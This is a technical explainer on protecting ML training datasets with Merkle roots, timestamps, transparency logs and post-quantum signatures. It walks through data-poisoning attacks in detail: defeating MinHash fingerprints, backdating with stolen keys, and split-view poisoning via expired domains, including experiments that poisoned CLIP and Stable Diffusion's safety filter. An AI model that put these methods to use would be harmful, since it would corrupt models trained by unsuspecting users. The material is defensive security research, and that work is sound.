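An ordinary Merkle tree can prove that a record is included, but not that it is absent. To make absence provable, the tree can give every possible hash a fixed place. In the toy example there would be 100 places, and a record with hash 40 could only go in place 40, so the company can prove that the record is absent by showing that place 40 is empty. Sorting the hashes and showing that 37 and 43 are neighbours, with no 40 between them, is less reliable because a dishonest company could build the tree out of order and put 40 somewhere else.

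Such proofs can also reveal information about other books, though. Anyone can hash a book to find its place, and a proof about one book may show whether the place next to it is empty. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore call for a *zero-knowledge set*, whose proofs reveal no more than a defined amount about the other items. One tool they describe is a verifiable random function, which works like a hash function that only the holder of a secret key can compute. The holder can also prove that each result is correct. If the company uses this function to assign the places, outsiders can't work out which place belongs to which book.

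These proofs apply only to exact bytes, so a proof that a photo is absent doesn't rule out a resized copy. Likewise, a proof that the novelist's book is absent wouldn't rule out a different edition. The proofs also don't guarantee that the company committed to the data it really used for training.

### Removing samples after signing

Sometimes a curator has to remove samples from a dataset that is already signed. Suppose a pedestrian's conversation is audible on clip 415, and she asks the city to delete it. Without the clip the root changes and the check fails, just as it would after an attack. The city therefore signs a new statement:

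M₂ = (dataset name, version 2, new root, number of records, H(M₁), list of removals)

Here M₁ is the signed statement for version 1, and the list gives the identifier and record hash of every sample removed. A user who has the record hashes from version 1 can remove the listed ones, rebuild the tree and compare its root with the new root. If the roots match, the city changed nothing else. The user doesn't need the deleted recordings for this check.

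A dishonest signer could still remove samples to sabotage the model, but would have to list them. If almost all the removed samples were trucks, for example, that would be a reason to investigate.

As with a corrected label, a storage attacker can restore the old version, including the clip the city promised to delete. Users need a record the attacker can't change, such as a public log of signed roots, to tell which version is current.

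Publishing the removals can itself do harm, as LAION-5B shows. The German non-profit LAION published this dataset as a list of links to more than five billion images, with captions. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse, and LAION took the dataset offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected material.

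Many people already had copies of the old dataset and needed to know what to delete, but an exact list of the 2,236 links would have been a guide to illegal images. Publishing only hashes of the links would have carried the same risk, because anyone with the old dataset could hash its entries and look for matches. LAION removed a larger group of mostly harmless links at the same time, so comparing the two versions doesn't reveal which links were illegal. A signed list of removals for this kind of material would need the same precaution and should not give a reason for each item.

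### Approximate fingerprints

Roots can't show that two datasets are similar. Changing a single record gives a completely different root, so the roots of LAION-5B and its cleaned version would have nothing in common. In May 2025, the security company Trail of Bits released *Datasig*, a tool that computes a fingerprint that does allow such comparisons. The aim is to find out, without access to the data itself, whether a model's training data overlapped with a dataset that later turned out to be compromised.

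The fingerprint estimates the Jaccard index of two datasets A and B, which is the number of samples they share divided by the number of different samples in both together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Datasig uses a method called MinHash. The basic version hashes every sample with 400 different functions and keeps only the smallest value from each. For any one function, two datasets have the same smallest value if the sample with the smallest value across both datasets belongs to both. This happens with probability J, so the share of the 400 values that agree estimates J. The typical error is at most about 1/√400, or 5%, and a longer fingerprint would reduce it.

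Trail of Bits tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, and got good estimates from fingerprints of only a few kilobytes. Comparing the full training set with half of it gave an estimated overlap of 52.5%, when the true figure was 50%. Comparing all the images with the test set alone gave 13% instead of 14.28%.

That margin of error is wide enough to hide a poisoning attack. Suppose the fingerprint covers the labels as well as the audio, and an attacker relabels 48 of the city's 9,600 clips. The original and altered datasets contain 9,648 distinct records between them and share 9,552, so J is about 99%. On average, only four of the 400 values will differ. A user who accepts any dataset within the 5% margin would accept this one, even though Dahme's network misclassified nearly all its test trucks after the same number of edits.

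The user could require all 400 values to match. The altered dataset would then have less than a 2% chance of passing if the attacker picks the 48 clips at random. If only one clip is altered, the chance rises to about 92%.

A clever attacker would choose which clips to replace instead of picking at random. Everyone has to use the same 400 functions for the fingerprints to be comparable, so the attacker can find out which clips produce the smallest value for each function. The attacker keeps those clips, of which there are at most 400, and can replace all the others as long as no new clip produces an even smaller value. In a dataset of this size, about 96% of new clips would meet that condition, and the attacker can discard the rest. The resulting dataset has the same fingerprint as the original, even though more than 95% of its clips are new. Adding duplicates also leaves the fingerprint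 unchanged, because a repeated sample produces the same values as before.

The Trail of Bits tests did not include an attacker of this kind. Datasig is still useful for finding datasets that overlap, but a signed fingerprint can't replace a signed root, because an attacker can construct a very different dataset that matches the fingerprint.

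## Proving when a record was signed

A signed root fixes what a dataset contains, but anyone who holds the signing key can make another root and write any date on it. Suppose the attacker who wants 48 trucks relabelled in August works for the city and can use its key. The attacker makes 48 new records dated April, rebuilds the Merkle tree, signs the new root with an April date and deletes the old files. The new root and every record will verify. The chain of corrections won't reveal the change, because the attacker presents the false labels as the original ones.

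A thief with a copy of the key can do the same. When the city discovers the theft, it can *revoke* the key, which means telling users to stop accepting it. But nobody can distinguish a record the city signed in April from one the thief signed in August and dated April, so users have to reject everything the key has ever signed, including the genuine records. To keep the genuine records usable, the city needs evidence of their age that doesn't come from the signer.

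### Linked timestamps

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts with a service that keeps a copy of every document and records when it arrived. Such a service could read the documents, would need a lot of storage and might lose its copies. These problems disappear if customers send only a hash, and the service adds the date, signs both and returns them. But the service can still sign a false date for a customer who bribes it.

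Their remedy was to link each certificate to the one before. The nth customer sends a hash yₙ and a customer number idₙ, and the service signs

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here tₙ is the time, and the link Lₙ contains the previous request and a hash of that request's link. Once the next request arrives, the service tells the customer the identity of the next requester.

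Suppose the city is customer 5,000 and a hospital is customer 5,001. The hospital's certificate contains the city's hash. If the city later bribes the service to certify a different hash as number 5,000, anyone can ask the hospital for its certificate and see the original hash. The service also can't give a request a future date, because the certificate would have to contain requests that nobody has made yet. The only way left for a dishonest service to cheat is to invent a chain of false customers longer than anyone checking would be willing to follow.

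The scheme fails if the hospital has thrown away its certificate. Haber and Stornetta therefore describe a version that links each request to the next k requests, so that a checker can ask any of k customers. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, replaced the chain with a Merkle tree. All the hashes from an hour or a day go into one tree, and its root is published somewhere public, such as a newspaper that libraries keep on microfilm. Each customer stores only their own inclusion proof. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows the hash that Surety published in a 2018 issue of the New York Times.

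Haber and Stornetta also proposed a scheme with no central service. The document's hash seeds a random number generator, whose output selects k other users, and each of them signs the hash with the current time. To get signatures for a false time, an attacker has to keep altering the document until the generator selects k accomplices. If a fraction ε of the users would cooperate, this takes about ε⁻ᵏ attempts. Forcing the attacker to make about 10²⁴ attempts would take 24 witnesses if one user in ten were corrupt, and 525 if nine in ten were. Haber and Stornetta add that the altered document must also look plausible, but this offers little protection for a dataset of recordings, since an attacker can make a vast number of inaudible changes to a clip.

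All these timestamps show that a record existed by a certain time. The record could be older, so Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp only as evidence against backdating, which is enough to expose retroactive tampering. To show that a record is no older than a certain time, the signer can include something unpredictable in it, such as the latest published root. If a roadside microphone includes the 13:00 root in a record and gets that record into the 14:00 root, it must have signed the record between those times, although the sound could still come from an older recording.

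### Timestamp authorities

Most people today use the simple design, in which customers trust a service to sign the right time. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, defines it. The customer sends a hash and a random number to a *timestamp authority*, which never sees the data itself. The authority returns a signed token with the hash, the time, a serial number and the same random number, which shows that the reply is fresh. The city could send the authority the root of each day's records and keep the token next to them.

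An attacker with access to the city's key now needs the authority's help to backdate a root. This helps a lot if the two organisations are independent, but not at all if the city runs its own authority on the same network. Anyone who steals the authority's key can issue tokens for any date, so a theft puts all the authority's earlier tokens in doubt. The standard suggests getting tokens from two authorities, so that a forger would have to compromise both.

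### Keys that can't sign for the past

Another defence limits what a thief can do with a stolen key. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey, and separately Mihir Bellare and Sara Miner, published schemes in which the secret key changes at regular intervals. At the end of each day, for example, the signer computes the next day's key with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, then erases the old one. A thief who steals the key on day 30 can compute the keys for later days but not for earlier ones.

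Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for the logs of machines that an intruder might take over. Each entry carries a keyed hash, and after each entry the machine replaces the key with the key's own hash. A trusted server that knows the first key can compute the later ones and check the entries. This would suit a roadside microphone that thieves could break open. The public can't check the entries, though, because anyone with the keys to check them could also forge them.

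Bellare and Miner achieved the same for digital signatures, with a public key that never changes. The private key consists of secret numbers. After each period, the signer squares each number and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N, a large number that is the product of two primes the signer has erased. If N were 77, a secret number 2 would become 4, then 16, then 25 (the remainder of 256), then 9. Recovering an earlier key requires finding square roots of these remainders, which is as hard as factoring N. Each signature includes its period, so a signature for day 10 made with the key of day 30 fails the check.

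A simpler method works with any signature scheme. The signer creates 365 key pairs, one for each day of the coming year, publishes a Merkle root of the public keys, and erases each private key at the end of its day. Sigstore, a signing service for software and models, uses certificates that last only minutes.

These schemes protect against thieves but not insiders, because a dishonest signer can keep the old keys. A nightly backup of the signing machine might also save them by accident.

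### Transparency logs

A *transparency log* is a public list of signed entries that the operator can only add to. Google engineers published the best-known design, Certificate Transparency, in 2013 to expose false website certificates. In a log for datasets, each entry could give the dataset's name, version and signed root, and the operator would add the time. The operator keeps the entries in its own Merkle tree and regularly signs a statement, called a *tree head*, that gives the tree's root and the number of entries.

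An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, just as it shows that a record is in a dataset. A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown since an earlier tree head. Suppose a reader saved the root of the toy tree from the previous section, 54, when it had four entries. With eight entries, the root is 34. The operator sends the reader 96, the value above the four new entries. The reader computes 3 × 54 + 7 × 96 = 834. The last two digits match the new root, so the first four entries haven't changed.

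If the operator had altered the fourth entry, the new root would be 20. With a real hash function, the operator couldn't find a value that hashes with 54 to give 20. When the old number of entries isn't a power of two, the operator sends a few more values, which the reader uses to rebuild both roots. For a log with a billion entries, the proof is about a kilobyte.

The log also shows which version of a dataset is current, because an attacker who restores version 1 in storage can't remove version 2 from the log. The reader has to require a recent tree head, since an attacker on the network could supply one from before version 2 was logged.

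Public entries help against a signer who plans ahead, too. Haber and Stornetta point out that timestamps work well for documents that nobody yet has a reason to alter. A company that timestamps all its papers every day can't rewrite the incriminating ones once it learns which they are. But someone who knows in April that they will want to hide the trucks can timestamp two versions of the dataset, one with correct labels and one with 48 false ones. In August they delete the correct version, and the false one still has a genuine April timestamp. A timestamp authority that receives only hashes can't detect this. In a public log that names each dataset and version, everyone could see two different roots for version 1.

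### A key stolen on day 30

Suppose that every hour the city builds a Merkle tree over the records it signed in the past hour and enters the tree's root in a log. Users accept a record only if it is under the first root logged after the record's claimed time. At 14:40 on day 30, a thief copies the signing key and then forges a record, dated day 10, that labels clip 412 as a car.

The forged record's signature is valid. What happens next depends on how the thief tries to get the record accepted:

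| What the thief does | What the user's check finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the forged record with an inclusion proof from day 10 | The hashes don't lead to the root logged that day | Rejected |
| Enters the forged record in the log on day 30 | The log's date is 20 days later than the record's | Rejected |
| Bribes the operator to rewrite day 10 | The new log is inconsistent with tree heads that readers saved since then | Rejected, if somebody saved one |
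| Dates a forgery 14:05 on day 30 and gets it into the 15:00 root | Nothing wrong | Accepted |
| Dates a forgery day 31 and logs it that day | Nothing wrong | Accepted until the city revokes the key |

So the log protects records from the first 29 days and most of the 30th, but the thief can forge new records for as long as users trust the key. The city can shorten that time by comparing the log with its own list of submissions every hour, since a root that it didn't submit would reveal the theft.

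Suppose the city finds such a root on day 33. It tells users to reject anything signed with this key and logged after 14:00 on day 30. It has to sign this announcement with a different key, since the thief could use the stolen one to sign fake announcements. Everything logged up to 14:00 remains valid. Users will also reject three days of genuine records, which the city should sign again only after comparing the files with copies the thief couldn't reach. If the city can't tell when the theft happened, it has to choose an earlier cut-off, which invalidates more genuine records.

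A thief can backdate a forgery by almost the full interval between logged roots, which is just under an hour with hourly logging and almost a day with daily logging. Frequent logging takes little storage, since a root every minute adds up to 525,600 roots a year, or about 17 megabytes of hashes. Legitimate delays in collecting records are harder to handle. If a microphone has no network connection and somebody collects its records once a day, the rule must allow for a day's delay, so a thief can backdate by a day however often the city logs its roots.

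### One log, two histories

A dishonest operator can keep two versions of the log, one with the genuine root for the traffic dataset and one with the thief's, and show the second only to the engineer who trains the model. The operator only adds entries to each version, so consistency proofs work for the readers of both. But no consistency proof can connect the two versions, so the operator has to keep the two groups of readers apart. If one reader from each group compares tree heads, the operator's signatures on those tree heads prove the fraud.

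Readers rarely compare the tree heads they receive with each other, so independent organisations called *witnesses* check them instead. Each witness keeps the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. An honest witness therefore won't sign tree heads from two conflicting versions of the log. Readers accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

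Suppose there are n witnesses and readers require k signatures. To get k signatures on each of two conflicting versions of the log, the operator needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses who sign both. With seven witnesses and a requirement of four signatures, one dishonest witness is enough. If readers require five, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, and the log still works when two witnesses are offline. Witnesses don't check whether the entries are accurate, so they will sign a tree head that covers a false label.

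### How signatures age

Training data can stay in use for decades, but signature schemes may not last that long. Root.cz's *Starý 512bitový RSA kľúč z Netscape 4.51 padol za 32 hodín* describes an experiment by Matthew McPherrin, who looked for old keys in the installation files of early web browsers. Netscape 4.51, from March 1999, trusted an organisation whose key was only 512 bits long. The key was for RSA, a signature scheme whose public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. McPherrin found them in about 32 hours on a desktop processor and signed a new certificate. The old browser accepted it when he set the date back to the browser's era.

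Someone who relied on a dataset signed with that key would be in the same position as the browser. They couldn't tell from the signature alone whether a record was made in 1999 or forged last week. Breaking a signature scheme has the same effect as stealing every key that uses it, including the keys of timestamp authorities and log operators.

A large quantum computer would break RSA keys of any practical length, as well as elliptic-curve schemes such as Ed25519, which takes the least computation to sign with today. The Quantum Insider's *Cloudflare Accelerates Quantum-Security Push as New Research Shrinks Timeline* (2026) reports an estimate by the start-up Oratomic that a machine with about 10,000 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) could break P-256, a widely used elliptic-curve standard. US federal agencies must switch their most important systems to quantum-resistant signatures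 by the end of 2031 and the rest by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* notes that signature keys tend to last longer than encryption keys, which makes them more attractive targets when time on a quantum computer is scarce. A key used to authenticate a popular dataset for 20 years would be one such target.

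### Which schemes the 2026 results affect

RSA keys have also become easier to break with ordinary computers. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit challenge number on 3 September 2026, using about 4,900 days of GPU time worth some $414,000. AI agents helped adapt an existing program to GPUs, and the underlying method was old. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude sixteen days later.

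The usual formula for this method's running time puts the work for a 1024-bit key at roughly 80 times that for the 862-bit one, or a little over $30 million at the same prices. A 2048-bit key would take about 90 billion times as much work as the 862-bit one, and Ivezic puts it out of reach of ordinary computers. These two factoring records don't threaten a city that signed its data with 2048-bit RSA, but any old dataset with a 1024-bit signature needs other evidence of its age.

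Researchers also forged 1024-bit RSA signatures without factoring the key. The computation took five months and would have taken a single processor core 1,380 years, according to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026). The method works only on signatures without padding, the fixed data that standard formats add before signing. The attacker must first send the key a huge number of requests, which some hardware signing devices allow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*. A key in such a device is therefore safer if the device refuses to sign raw numbers. Google DeepMind's agents later found that padding gives no protection when the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more, according to the Russian-language report *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). Their result doesn't threaten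 keys of 2048 bits or longer.

HAWK, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, was a candidate for a US standard and had withstood two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model working with one researcher, found an attack in 60 hours that halves HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the attack cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but their keys would have to double in size to be as strong as intended. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after publication, according to Qtonic Quantum. Nobody had deployed it. The attack exploits a symmetry specific to HAWK, so it doesn't affect ML-DSA, the standard that Dahme chose for the traffic labels.

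ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its lattices have extra structure that keeps keys and signatures small. In a result from 30 November, an unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that exploits this structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that at real key sizes the algorithm is vastly slower than the best attacks already known, which are themselves far from practical. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest version of ML-DSA. The algorithm's advantage appears only as the structured blocks of the lattice grow, and ML-DSA keeps these blocks at a fixed size and adds more of them for more strength.

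The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic still regards the finding as "a limited signal" that structured lattices may have weaknesses. But staying with Ed25519 would be worse, because a far smaller quantum computer could break it.

| Scheme | Effect of the 2026 results | Would a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, up to 896 bits | Within reach of a company with enough GPUs | Yes |
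| RSA, 1024 bits | Unpadded signatures forged; factoring now looks affordable for a wealthy attacker | Yes |
| RSA, 2048 bits or more | Still safe from ordinary computers | Yes |
| Ed25519, P-256 | Lower estimates of the quantum computer needed | Yes |
| HAWK | Key strength halved; withdrawn | Not by any known practical attack on the larger versions |
| ML-DSA | A new quantum attack, useless at real key sizes | Not by any known practical attack |
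| SLH-DSA | None | Not by any known practical attack |

SLH-DSA, the last entry, is a standard that relies only on hash functions, and Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* confirms that the lattice attack does not affect it. Its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes in the standard's original versions, which is a lot to store for every label. Signing one root an hour produces about 69 megabytes of signatures a year, which a curator can easily store.

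The review group recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. A curator could sign each root with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA and require users to check both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both schemes. Software for new schemes may also be faulty, so *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) discusses pairing the new signature with an elliptic-curve one. The elliptic-curve signature helps only until quantum computers arrive, but software bugs are a more immediate danger.

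### Renewing old timestamps

Switching to a new signature scheme protects only new records, but Bayer and colleagues showed that a timestamp can keep an old signature useful after its scheme has failed. Suppose the city signs its dataset with Ed25519 in 2026. In 2030 it gets a timestamp on the dataset and signature together, from a service that uses ML-DSA. In 2038 somebody builds a quantum computer that can forge Ed25519 signatures. A user in 2040 can still accept the old signature, because the timestamp shows that it existed in 2030, when only the holder of the key could have made it.

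Timestamps also become less secure with age, and they can be renewed the same way. Haber and Stornetta first proposed timestamping only the old certificate C. A year later, Bayer and colleagues corrected this by requiring the new timestamp to cover both the document D and C. The old certificate contains only a hash of the document, so if that hash function is broken, as MD5 was, a renewed certificate could match two different documents. Hashing D again with a secure function ties the new timestamp to the document's actual bytes.

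Quantum computers threaten today's signatures far more than they threaten SHA-256. As long as SHA-256 remains secure, the city can renew everything, even a billion images, with one short request to timestamp the signed root, provided that the tree also covers the annotators' signatures. If SHA-256 were weakening, the city would have to reread every recording and build a new tree with a different hash function.

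Renewal only works if it happens before the old scheme breaks, and whoever breaks it first may keep quiet, so a curator should renew early instead of waiting for an announcement. Keeping some evidence that doesn't depend on signatures also helps. Haber and Stornetta remark that linking fixes the order of events without signatures, and a root on a library's microfilm does the same. If a newspaper prints the city's root in 2026, and that root covers the signatures as well as the records, the printed copy will still show in 2046 that both existed 20 years earlier, even if every signature scheme from 2026 has failed.

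## Datasets published as lists of web links

The city stores its own recordings, so it can sign a Merkle root and give the files to anyone who wants to train on them. Curators of large image datasets, by contrast, often publish only a table in which each row holds an image's web address, its caption and a few details such as its size. Each user then has to download the images from the original websites.

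One reason to publish links instead of images is size. CommonPool is a table of links to 12.8 billion images, with captions, released in 2023 for DataComp, a competition in assembling training data. The table takes up 3 terabytes, and the images take up 450 terabytes. Another reason is copyright. LAION releases the LAION-5B table under a permissive licence, but the images keep their own copyright.

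A curator who hosts no images can also refer complaints to the websites that do. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B and wanted them taken down. One of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting them was responsible. Links do have one advantage over copies for the people pictured, because once a website deletes a photo, later downloads of the dataset no longer include it.

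A signature on a table of web addresses and captions covers only that text. The address and caption can stay the same for years while the owner of the address replaces the image.

### Buying expired domains

When a user visits an address on the list, nothing guarantees that they will receive the same image the curator found there earlier. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how cheaply an outsider could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They call the attack *split-view poisoning* because the curator and the user see different things at the same address.

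A domain (the "example.org" part of a web address) belongs to its owner only while the owner pays a regular fee. If the payments stop, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The new owner can then send different images whenever someone requests the old ones, so they don't need to know when the next download will happen. Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware or take over email addresses.

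Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then calculated the share of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on expired domains, buying those with the most images per dollar first. The last column of the table gives that share multiplied by the size of the dataset.

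| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Share for $1,000, at least | Images for $1,000, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
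| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

Older datasets tend to have a larger share of expired domains, but newer ones are so much bigger that the same money buys control of far more images. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have been enough to control 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images).

COYO-700M came out during the study, so Carlini and colleagues could test it on the day of its release. An attacker could already have taken control of 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for under $1,000. The curators had needed almost a year to collect the dataset, and some of the first domains they visited had expired by then.

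### Who would receive the altered images

Carlini and colleagues call their attack "retroactive" because it poisons a dataset after the curators have built it. It affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains, so the danger depends on how many people still download these datasets from the web.

To find out, they bought six domains from each dataset, the three with the most images and three at random, and logged all requests for a year from August 2022. About 15 million requests arrived each month, some of them from ordinary visitors and search engines. They therefore counted a computer as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the purchased domains, including at least one from each domain, and if at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For Conceptual Captions, 64 of 2,401 internet addresses met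 these conditions.

The researchers found over 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. The true number is probably higher, since the count leaves out anyone who spread a download over several machines or wanted only part of a dataset. People rarely download the billion-image datasets whole, but they often use them as a source for smaller ones. The domains the researchers bought returned a "not found" error for every image request, so the study poisoned nobody's data.

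About 77% of the traffic carried the same browser identifier, which is hard-coded in img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets. An attacker could send the altered image only to requests with that identifier and a harmless one to all others, so someone who opened a suspicious link in an ordinary browser would see nothing wrong.

### What 1,000 images can do

The captions are fixed in the table, so an attacker can change only the images, which is less useful than controlling the captions. Earlier poisoning experiments on this kind of model let the attacker choose both, so Carlini and colleagues tested whether changing the images alone was enough to poison a model.

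They used CLIP, a type of model that learns from captioned images to place pictures and texts in a common space, with matching ones close together. To classify a picture, the user gives the model a list of labels and picks the one closest to the picture. An attacker who wants a certain photo classified as an apple can find images with "apple" in the caption on domains that are for sale, buy the domains, and replace those images with the photo, so that training moves the photo closer to the word "apple".

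Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten labels, they chose 1,000 suitable captions and replaced the linked pictures with a single unrelated one. In a second attack, they took ten harmless pictures and paired each with 1,000 captions marked as unsafe in LAION's table, aiming to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat the harmless pictures as pornographic. The domains for each attack would have cost at most $1,000 in total.

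The first attack succeeded for 60% of its targets. The paper reports a success rate above 90% for the second, but its appendix gives 90%, which would be nine pictures out of ten. Each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset. Dahme's 48 truck labels covered 0.5% of the traffic clips, a share 2,000 times larger, but they caused almost a whole class to be misclassified, while this attack affects a single picture chosen in advance.

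The percentages are rough because there were only ten targets of each kind. Training such a model is expensive, so all 20 attacks shared one training run, which contained 20,000 poisoned images rather than 1,000. A user who removes repeated images before training would also delete nearly all the copies, unless the attacker made each one slightly different. Still, the experiment shows that fixed captions don't protect a dataset, because an attacker can choose the captions that suit the attack.

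### Has anyone done this?

Carlini and colleagues looked for domains whose images and owner had both changed since the dataset came out. For Conceptual Captions, they had the original images to compare with. Among domains with more than ten images, they found one match, and its new owner was a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image. They found two more candidates by comparing exact hashes, but the owners had only let their registration lapse temporarily, and the images were the same pictures saved differently.

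Researchers checking LAION-400M for changes had no original files to compare against, only the CLIP embedding of each original image. By August 2022, the embeddings of some 183 million images had changed noticeably, across 4.2 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains. The researchers inspected a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

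This is good evidence that nobody had attacked Conceptual Captions on a large scale. The evidence is weaker for LAION-400M, where a small attack could easily be missing from the sample. The search also ended before the paper made the method widely known, so it can't rule out attacks since then.

The nearest thing to a real case of tampering after collection is a protest that *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* describes. After the release of Stable Diffusion, artists on the website ArtStation uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" to spoil future training data. They did this openly, on their own pages, before any curator had collected the pictures.

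### Publishing a hash of each image

Curators can defend against tampering by publishing each image's SHA-256 hash next to its address and caption when they first download it. Users later discard any image that doesn't match its hash. For CommonPool, 12.8 billion hashes of 32 bytes come to about 410 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the 450 terabytes of images.

An unsigned hash is enough to protect against someone who controls only the image's address, because that attacker can't edit the table. The curators should also sign a Merkle root over the table's rows to protect against a storage attacker on the site that hosts it. The root covers the hashes rather than the images, so a user can verify the whole table even if half the images have disappeared.

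The hash has to cover the image itself. LAION-5B originally came with hashes of the text of each address and caption. These could reveal an edit to the table, but an attacker who buys a domain can replace the images there without changing their addresses or captions, so the hashes would still match.

The timing of the hash also matters. If curators add hashes years later from a fresh download, they will certify any image that an attacker has substituted in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues published their own backup hashes for the datasets they had original or nearly original copies of. Even hashes made during collection can come too late. CommonPool's curators took addresses and captions from web snapshots going back to 2014 and downloaded the images afterwards. If a domain changed hands in between, the hash was computed from the new owner's image.

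Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper thought the attack was less interesting because it has a simple remedy and works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked this protection. Both are right, but the missing protection matters more than the attack's novelty to a user deciding whether to trust a download.

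Publishing hashes isn't enough either, because download scripts may not check them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity faces, had hashes long before the study, but their curators provided no download program, so users wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset. Only one script per dataset could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate program afterwards. A script that skips the check still downloads the pictures, so its users have no reason to notice that the check is missing.

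### The price of exact matching

Honest websites change their images all the time. They compress them to save bandwidth, crop them for a new layout or upload a sharper version, and each of these changes gives the file a new hash. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, using original files from 2018 and a new download from 2023:

| Conceptual Captions | Images | Share of the original |
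|---|---|---|
| Original dataset, 2018 | 3.3 million | 100% |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million | 88% |
| Still online with the same hash | 1.1 million | 33% |

In five years, the dataset lost 0.4 million images to dead links. The hash check would remove another 1.8 million, even though the search for attacks on this dataset had found none. To block an attacker who might control 0.1% of the images still available, a user who trains only on matching images therefore discards 62% of them. The remaining images, about a third of the original dataset, may also be a skewed sample, since they come disproportionately from websites that have not been redesigned.

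This explains why LAION made the check optional when it added hashes to LAION-400M. According to Carlini and colleagues, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) makes the same objection to hashing LAION's images, and adds that researchers who download the dataset at different times probably get different subsets of it.

The losses also make it easier for an attacker who only wants to remove images to hide the deletions. The new owner of a domain can return errors for images with certain captions, which leaves the hash check with nothing to examine. A missing clip is suspicious in the city's dataset, but a few thousand selective deletions would be hard to notice in a dataset that has lost two thirds of its images for innocent reasons.

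A more tolerant check is a *perceptual hash*, which gives similar values to pictures that look alike. A simple version shrinks the picture to a few dozen grey squares and records which are brighter than average, so compressing or resizing the picture hardly affects the result. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes for this reason.

Perceptual hashes work well against accidental changes but poorly against attackers. Researchers have shown how to adjust a picture until its perceptual hash matches a chosen value, and an attacker can find the value to match in the published table. Some attacks wouldn't need this step, because a perceptual hash ignores minor changes such as a small backdoor trigger in one corner. Carlini and colleagues concluded that switching to perceptual hashes would keep more images but would not meaningfully prevent poisoning, and that a cheap defence would need new ideas.

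The other solution is to store the images. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) describes a dataset whose maintainers keep copies of all the pictures, so changes on the original websites no longer affect it. They can do this because the pictures are, as far as they know, in the public domain. The original websites, often those of public institutions, also don't have to serve the same files to every new user. A dataset like this can have an ordinary signed manifest, and users lose no images to the hash check. But it has only 12 million images, about a thousandth as many as CommonPool, and copyright prevents most curators from storing billions of pictures from the open web.

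### What current datasets and tools do

Carlini and colleagues warned the curators of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now include SHA-256 hashes of their images. Three more large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes. Hong and colleagues list an image hash among CommonPool's columns. LAION's cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, contains a hash of each image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*.

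| Datasets | What the table offers for checking an image |
|---|---|
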